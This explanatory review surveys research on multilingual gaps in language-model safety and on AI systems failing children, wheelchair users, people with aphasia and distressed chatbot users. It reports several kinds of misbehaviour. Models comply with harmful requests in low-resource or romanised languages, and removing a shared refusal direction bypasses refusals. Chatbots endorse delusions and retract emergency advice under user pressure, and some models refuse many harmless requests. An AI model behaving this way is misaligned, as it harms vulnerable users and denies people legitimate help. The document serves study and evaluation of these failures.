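Unfamiliar spelling can have a similar effect even in a well-resourced language. Aya failed to refuse 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean, but 98% when Ifebi and colleagues wrote the Korean in Latin letters. Their results for other languages are harder to explain. Qwen's failure rate in Yoruba fell from 75% to zero after the conversion, which should change little because Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet.

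Poor understanding explains missing refusals better than it explains harmful answers. A model has to understand a request fairly well to give useful help, and many answers in African languages don't address the request. Partial understanding is more dangerous, because a model may understand the task but not the words that make it harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, to avoid mistaking garbled answers for unsafe ones.

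### Harm that does not trigger a refusal

Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili make up the third tier in Ifebi and colleagues' study. The probes could identify harmful requests in these languages, but the models often complied with them. The researchers conclude that the harm signal was present but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction. This is plausible, although a probe can also pick up differences that the model never uses.

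They also found that the angle between the harm signals in English and in other languages was 40 to 65 degrees for top-tier languages and 85 to 90 degrees for bottom-tier ones. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the bottom-tier result may only confirm that the signal is weak in those languages.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated a direction from harmless to harmful prompts in each language, then measured how much of the English direction it contained:

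retained signal = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

The table shows how far literal translations of harmful prompts move the hidden state along the refusal direction, measured at layer 16 of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A value of 100% means a translation moves it as far as the English prompt does.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
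| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%. Six are negative, which means harmful prompts moved the hidden state slightly away from refusal in those cases.

Native speakers also rewrote the prompts to fit local culture, but this made little difference to the retained signal. The directions for the literal and localised prompts had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 out of 1, so local phrasing is unlikely to be the main problem. Some of that similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same harmless prompts. The comparison is also between two versions within one language, so it does not show that the models understood Twi as well as English.

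Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the harm but fail to connect it to refusal. Their best example is Mistral complying with a harmful request in fluent Swahili. But the models also repeated prompts, switched languages and produced corrupted Amharic script, which suggests poor understanding. A low retained signal fits both explanations, and the researchers call their evidence correlational.

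The two studies' results for Swahili in Llama also conflict. Oppong and colleagues found by far their strongest transfer in Swahili, while Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation along the main refusal direction. The two teams used different prompts and defined the direction differently, so neither result is a settled fact about Swahili.

### Reward models that guess

Many developers train models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The reward model learns from preference data to pick the better of two answers, and the main model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model doesn't score good answers above bad ones in Hausa, this training teaches the main model nothing useful about safety in Hausa.

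In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) consider inaccurate reward models a central cause of the gap in safety training between languages. They report that reward models pick the better answer only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. They acknowledge that their key figures come mainly from one earlier study and need replication.

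In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated preference data into several languages and trained a reward model based on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The reward model was right in 63.3% of comparisons in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often different versions of Llama 2 gave harmful answers, leaving out irrelevant replies.

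| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's official chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Lucas and colleagues are right that the gap opens during safety training. But it was already 13 points after fine-tuning, which used no reward model, so random rewards cannot be the only cause. Adding the reward model then made the answers more harmful in both groups, even the one where it was more accurate than chance. This suggests that the reward model was poor in general, and we can learn little from the experiment about what a good one would do.

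The small gap before safety training is also uncertain, because only 33% of the model's answers in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones were relevant enough to count.

Both papers attribute the problem to a shortage of text in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns language in general. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that had seen more multilingual text, the harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2% instead of 70.6%. This is a small drop if the shortage is the root cause, though more text might have lowered the rate further.

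### One refusal mechanism for many languages

Other evidence suggests that models use much of the same mechanism to refuse requests in different languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) studied 14 languages and found that a direction calculated from English bypassed refusals in the others with near-perfect effectiveness. Directions from other safety-aligned languages transferred just as well. Ifebi and colleagues also cite Poppi and colleagues, who found that training a model to misbehave in one language weakened its safety in others, with only about 20% of its parameters involved.

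These findings are compatible with a large gap between languages. Removing the refusal direction shows that existing refusals depend on it, but harmful requests in some languages may still fail to activate it. Similarly, if closing one valve disables every sprinkler in a building, the sprinklers share that valve, but the smoke detectors that trigger them may never have worked in some rooms.

Ifebi and colleagues' measurements support this account. Along the main refusal direction, harmful and harmless requests in English were 9.7 units apart in Qwen, 6.1 in Aya and 2.8 in Llama. The averages for other languages were 5.3, 3.8 and 0.75, and the separation was close to zero in the bottom tier. The languages shared this direction, but the signal reaching it was much weaker outside English. Training that strengthens the signal in one language could therefore help in related languages, but might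 do little in languages where the model barely represents harm.

### Training in more languages

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reported safety training in six languages with minimal loss of general performance. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compare English-only and multilingual training more directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama models whose refusals other developers had deliberately removed, then trained them with direct preference optimization, which uses preference data without a separate reward model.

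The table gives the average attack success rate in six less-resourced European languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with refusals removed | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers, which is strong evidence of transfer between languages. Adding the other languages helped the larger model a lot. In Slovenian, its rate of harmful answers was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The multilingual set was 12 times as large, so some of the improvement may come from having more examples. These models had also learned to refuse before, and restoring refusals may be easier than teaching them from scratch.

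English-only training gives the smaller model a lower attack success rate than multilingual training does, but the share of answers in the user's own language also fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe even if the user can't read it. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only about 0.3 points on average after training in all 12 languages.

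Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) extended this kind of training to 44 languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the researchers replaced the harmful words with labelled blanks. They had a model translate the harmless template, then filled the blanks with harmful terms, local references or innocent alternatives. Each harmful request therefore had a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. They used these counterparts to train against needless refusals and to measure them.

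The next table compares four models before and after fine-tuning and preference training. The safety figures are averages over a test in up to 60 languages, and the last column gives scores on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
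| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. This is evidence against the view that safety training after pre-training cannot work in less-resourced languages. But Olmo's needless refusals rose sevenfold, and Llama lost 15.5 points in mathematics and 8.4 on a general knowledge test. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the ordinary instructions they mixed into the training partly caused the loss in mathematics.

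Some of the refusals may have been justified. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, and they often disagreed because a softened request still seemed harmful. But on a separate test of needless refusals, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, so needless refusals may have increased more than the table suggests.

A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing so many harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 32% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B also answered 0.4% of the harmful requests but refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones, although it refused 17% on the researchers' other set of prompts.

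Needless refusals can also help distinguish the causes. If a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Guaraní, training can reduce its harmful answers only by making it refuse both more often. If it can tell them apart but hasn't learned to refuse the harmful ones, training should reduce harmful answers without increasing needless refusals. Developers therefore need the rates of both harmful answers and needless refusals for each language.

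Local examples reveal failures that translation alone misses. Replacing generic terms with local ones, while keeping the rest of the wording fixed, did not make attacks more successful for most of the models, but it changed which requests succeeded. Fewer than half of the harmful tasks that succeeded with either version succeeded with both.

### Filters and self-checks

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate filter to check requests or answers. *SEALGuard* (2025), on Southeast Asian languages, warns that filters trained mainly on English can miss an unsafe request in another language that they would block in English. It also stresses that filters should raise few false alarms.

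Lucas and colleagues tested 20 filters on 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% on standard American English and 67.1% on the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and reduced the gap to 0.2 points or less, although filters still missed more harmful content in six dialects. The researchers see the remaining difference as evidence that later training can't fully make up for pre-training. But fine-tuning did close most of the accuracy gap, at least in a language the filters already handled well.

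Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, trained a small output filter on one model's answers in ten languages. The best version caught 89% of the unsafe or unusable answers that other models gave to plain harmful requests, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were unsafe or unusable. It did better on answers to jailbreaks, partly because more of those answers were unsafe.

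In ordinary use, where few answers are harmful, a safety filter would block far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, it blocks 90 of them along with 4,995 harmless answers. If it wrongly blocks harmless answers at twice that rate in Telugu, Telugu speakers lose twice as many of them.

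Atil and colleagues also instructed models to check their own answers for harm. Under one jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 had given unsafe answers up to 47.5% of the time, depending on the language, and self-checking removed at least 93% of them in every language that had any. But under the same jailbreak, self-checking raised Llama 70B's unsafe rate in English from 47.5% to about 84%.

The effect also varied by language within a single model. On plain harmful requests from one test set, self-checking cut Qwen 7B's rate of unsafe answers in Swahili from 36% to about 4%. In English, it raised the number of unsafe answers from 3 to 48 out of 520. A developer who tested this defence only in Swahili would have concluded that it worked. All the requests were harmful, so the study did not measure how often the models would refuse harmless ones.

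### Translating into English first

A developer can also translate each request into English, where safety training is strongest, and translate the answer back. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with ordinary writing tasks. Translation made the 8B models more fluent and correct in less-resourced languages but helped the 70B models little. They did not measure safety, so their results support translation mainly as a way to make small models more useful.

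Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds cost and delay, can erase the cultural context that makes a phrase harmful, and gives attackers another system to exploit. Mistranslation is a danger, as MultiJail's Bengali version of the car-theft question showed. Ifebi and colleagues also found that translating requests back and forth made models less likely to refuse. The share of Korean requests that Aya did not refuse rose from 14% to 51%. But their final prompts were in Korean, so a filter that checks an English translation might behave differently.

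Checking both the original request and its translation would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Suppose one check misses 30% of harmful requests, the other misses 20%, and each blocks 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and either check can block a request, together they miss 6% of harmful requests and block almost 10% of harmless ones.

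## Users the tests did not anticipate

People who use a wheelchair or are thinking about suicide cross the road in front of driverless cars and write to chatbots. Developers can't count these people in their data as easily as they can measure how much of their text is in Swahili, because few datasets record such details and people often have good reason to keep them private.

### Children and other pedestrians

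Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023). These programs draw a box around each person in a camera image. The researchers used 8,311 images from public driving datasets and labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children. The table shows miss rates, the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector failed to find.

| Detectors and conditions | Adults missed | Children missed |
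|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight, all images | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Average of all eight, by day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average of all eight, at night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, all images | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| PRNet, all images | 44.7% | 61.3% |

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or about 1.8 times as high. The ratio was much higher for some of the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN missed one in 19 adults and one in four children.

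The average gap for skin tone was only 0.44 points, with detectors missing light-skinned people slightly more often. That average combines gaps in opposite directions. The four general-purpose detectors missed more light-skinned people, while three of the four built specifically for pedestrians missed more dark-skinned people, though the difference was not statistically significant. Moura (2022) reports in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier research found standard models more precise for lighter skin. Li and colleagues tested more detectors, but their skin-tone results come from one American dataset with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

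Li and colleagues suggest that children may be harder to detect because they look smaller in an image. They repeated the test with fewer adults and found the same gap, which they take as evidence that the imbalance in their test data did not distort the result. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the detectors were trained on too few children. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall would help separate the two explanations.

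The researchers also suggest that rain may reduce the bias, because three detectors no longer missed significantly more children in rainy images. But the published miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the images contain only about 20 children. With so few children, a measured miss rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. The average gap was slightly wider in rain, at 21.6 points compared with 21.3 in dry weather.

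A robotaxi has several advantages over these detectors. Many driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which supplies its own light, so darkness and skin tone should matter less. A car can also brake for a solid object without identifying it as a child. It also receives many images of the same person. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of images would miss the child in ten consecutive images only 0.03% of the time. In practice, the misses are related, because a child who is small and badly lit in one image will probably be so in the next.

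Lidar does not remove the problem entirely. A small body reflects fewer pulses than a large one, and the lidar models trained in Cudal recognised hardly any people. There seem to be no public measurements of miss rates by age for production cars, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap remains in those cars.

### Wheelchairs and canes

About 528 pedestrians using wheelchairs died in US road collisions from 2006 to 2012, and their risk of death was about 36% higher than that of other pedestrians, according to Medical Xpress (2015). That is about 75 deaths a year over roughly three trillion miles of driving, so a fleet as dangerous as American drivers would kill a wheelchair user about once every 40 billion miles. Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show whether its cars do better, so safety for wheelchair users has to be tested more directly.

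According to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), the widely used driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and the Waymo Open Dataset have no separate label for pedestrians with mobility aids. Nobody can therefore calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users from these datasets' labels. The researchers filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, annotated over 28,000 images and trained seven detectors on some of them.

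The detector with the best overall score got 72 out of 100 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without aids and 9 for cane users. The score reflects both finding a person and putting them in the right category, and the detectors often misclassified cane users as pedestrians without aids. A car that made this mistake would still detect the person but might overestimate how fast they can cross.

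The wheelchair result is encouraging, but it comes from detectors trained on labelled wheelchairs filmed in the same car park and on the same day as the test footage. The camera was on a four-metre pole, well above the usual height of a car's camera. The people in the images were a few graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, and they may not move as real users do. One of the two test clips contains 7,770 boxes around cane users, but these come from only three continuous tracks.

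Automated vehicles also have to accommodate wheelchair users as passengers. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, tested whether models could tell types of wheelchair apart, so that a vehicle could adapt to its rider. The models did well on 467 clean images from outside their training data but worse when the researchers blurred the images heavily.

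A system can label a person correctly and still mispredict how they will move. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes her friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and sometimes seems to follow an erratic path. Passers-by who misunderstand what he is doing grab the chair and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus expects machines to understand him no better than these passers-by do, because developers often discard unusual data as noise.

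A frequently repeated story is about a simulation attributed to Treviranus. In Moura's account, a researcher showed a driving model images of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair. The model did not recognise the friend as a person, drove through the intersection and hit her. 1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier* (2023), a set of unsigned study notes, adds that later models trained to recognise wheelchair users did the same with "greater confidence".

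This is weak evidence about driving systems in general. Neither account identifies the models or gives the number of trials, Moura calls the evidence anecdotal, and Treviranus's 2017 essay describes Adam but no simulation. An example shows how the error could happen. Software built on the assumption that a wheelchair moves the way it faces, at 1.5 metres per second, would predict that the user will be 4.5 metres ahead after three seconds. Someone moving backwards at that speed would be 4.5 metres behind, so the prediction would be wrong by nine metres. Training on more people who move forwards could strengthen the assumption. Lidar can help by measuring the chair's actual movement, if the software gives that measurement more weight than the direction the chair is facing.

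### Speech with long pauses

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often a stroke. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of research recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these, 38%, or about 50 transcripts, were harmful in ways such as inventing violence or implying false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

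Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide this problem. It counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. If clips average 20 words and 1% of clips contain ten invented words each, the inventions add only half a percentage point to the error rate, but a doctor reading one of those transcripts could be badly misled.

Later systems have reduced the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful hallucinations on the AphasiaBank recordings, although its model got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Its developers removed the repetitions by deleting fragments shorter than 50 milliseconds.

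Ordinary transcription errors are still much more common for people with aphasia. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), a later version of Whisper had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for older people without it. The study's own system reduced these rates to 24.5% and 12.0%, but the gap between the groups hardly changed, and the highest error rate for any speaker with aphasia was still 55%.

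Whisper can also invent text when nobody is speaking. One version did so for 40.3% of non-speech recordings in a 2025 test cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This helps explain why long pauses are risky, although the figure is not a failure rate for conversations. Other developers have trained models on Whisper's transcripts, so its mistakes can spread to systems that never processed the original recordings.

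### Rare users of a very large service

Small percentages can mean many people when a system has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT. The service had 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure Raicu attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
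|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and they depend heavily on the accuracy of OpenAI's detection methods. If 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects four fifths of them (0.04%) but wrongly flags another 0.03% of users, the estimate will be 0.07%, and over 40% of the people flagged will be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low if many users reveal their distress only indirectly.

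Random testing would miss many conversations in which users show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 contains such signs, explicit or implicit, so a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 60% chance of containing none. The company therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are difficult. In automated tests on more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version.

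These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the conversations are unusually hard. The meaning of a perfect score is also unclear, because the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI does not break down these estimates by age. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. The allegation does not establish what caused the death or how often such cases occur, but it is a good reason to test chatbots' responses to minors separately. When a teenager and an adult write the same words, the teenager may need a different answer, such as help finding a trusted adult, and the chatbot may lack information about the user's age.

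If only 50 of 1,000 test conversations are from teenagers and the model answers all 50 well, its failure rate for teenagers could still be as high as 6%.

### Why short tests miss long conversations

A single-turn test scores a chatbot's answer to one message, so it misses failures that develop later in a conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that correctly told a simulated patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played down the symptom without adding any new medical information.

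Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 200 answers has an 87% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. The risk per answer can also rise, because a chatbot bases each answer on the conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes. If it has agreed with a delusion fifty times, it is likely to agree again.

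In 2025, OpenAI described long conversations as particularly challenging and said the updated GPT-5's safety "holds up better" in them, which implies that earlier models' safeguards had weakened over long exchanges. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested later models on conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers gave each model part of a conversation, asked it for the next reply and had another model score that reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The main test used excerpts of up to 20 messages.

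The rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added to the conversation. This is a large increase, but the shorter and longer tests may not have included exactly the same cases, because only conversations with enough earlier messages could be extended.

Newer models do better in some ways. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o and 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. It also helped with harm in under 1% of replies. But it became more likely to support delusions and less likely to discourage violence as the conversation got longer. OpenAI's high reliability score is compatible with this result, because its published comparison of long conversations concerned requests for self-harm instructions, and a model can reliably refuse those requests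 but still encourage a delusion.

The rates in *DelusionEval* are not estimates for ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose excerpts containing harmful behaviour. Their automated judge also matched human labels only 78% of the time. Each model had to continue a conversation in which most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, so a model that would have challenged the delusion at the start had no chance to do so.

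### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

Many researchers use a language model to play the user, so that no distressed person has to talk to an unsafe chatbot. This also lets them repeat the same situation and change one detail at a time. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 invented personas to test how chatbots respond when users reveal distress in different ways. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a judge model scores whether the chatbot recognises the user's level of risk and whether it responds protectively or harmfully.

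Simulations can also test how well short tests predict behavior in longer conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. When a chatbot's first answer broke one of the study's requirements, about 68% of its answers at each later turn did too. A bad first answer is therefore a useful warning, but a good one doesn't guarantee that later answers will be safe.

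The main doubt is whether simulated users behave like real ones. The companion-chatbot study used 20 turns because most pilot conversations had converged by about the fifteenth. Such early convergence may be more typical of the language model playing the user than of a person who returns every night for months. *AI Psychosis* (2026) simulates 34-turn conversations with users based on people's Reddit posts, because those people's real chatbot conversations were unavailable. By contrast, the collection behind *DelusionEval* contains 391,562 real messages.

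Real transcripts record what users actually said, but not how they would have responded to a better answer from the chatbot. Researchers can get that response from a simulated user, though it will be invented. They could combine the two methods by first checking whether their simulated users reproduce the patterns in real conversations, then using them to test how different answers change what happens next.

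### Finding people without exposing them

Collecting more data about disabled people can help developers find failures, but disclosure carries risks. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop participant who could not buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. Whittaker and colleagues also warn that companies may reuse health data for purposes people did not agree to.

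Workshop participants reported that low-paid online workers sometimes labelled people as disabled based on little more than a guess. Such guesses would miss many people whose disabilities are not visible, and would label others as disabled who don't consider themselves disabled. Moura argues that developers should not substitute synthetic data for better data about disabled people, and should involve disabled people in checking the systems.

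Participatory collection gives people more control over their data. In France, members of a cooperative for people with rare illnesses contributed their own data to improve understanding of their conditions. A developer of driverless cars could similarly pay wheelchair users to record journeys, let them decide what to share and ask them which situations the tests had missed. For chatbots, people who have recovered from a crisis could donate conversations, but those with the worst outcomes would be least likely to take part. Minors are even harder to include, because asking a parent for consent may reveal a conversation that the child wanted to keep private.

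Developers can also protect privacy by recording less detail. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset that does this with depth images, which record the shape of a wheelchair without the colours and fine detail of an ordinary photograph. Conversations are much harder to make anonymous because the words themselves can identify someone.

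Moore and colleagues removed names and other identifiers with software, then had eight people check the excerpts by hand. They could not reliably remove identifying details from the versions with hundreds of extra messages, so they did not release those versions. As a result, other researchers can't repeat the test of long conversations on the same data.

Small groups also produce uncertain results, even when each person contributes a lot of data. If n replies come from people who each contribute m of them, the effective sample size is approximately

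n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ measures how similar the results are within one person's conversations. Suppose 18 people each contribute 350 replies and ρ is 0.05. The 6,300 replies are then worth only about 341 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 50% failure rate is about 5 percentage points instead of 1. Doubling the number of replies per person raises the effective sample size only to about 350, while doubling the number of people raises it to about 683. Researchers who want a more precise estimate therefore need to recruit more people, even if each of them shares less.
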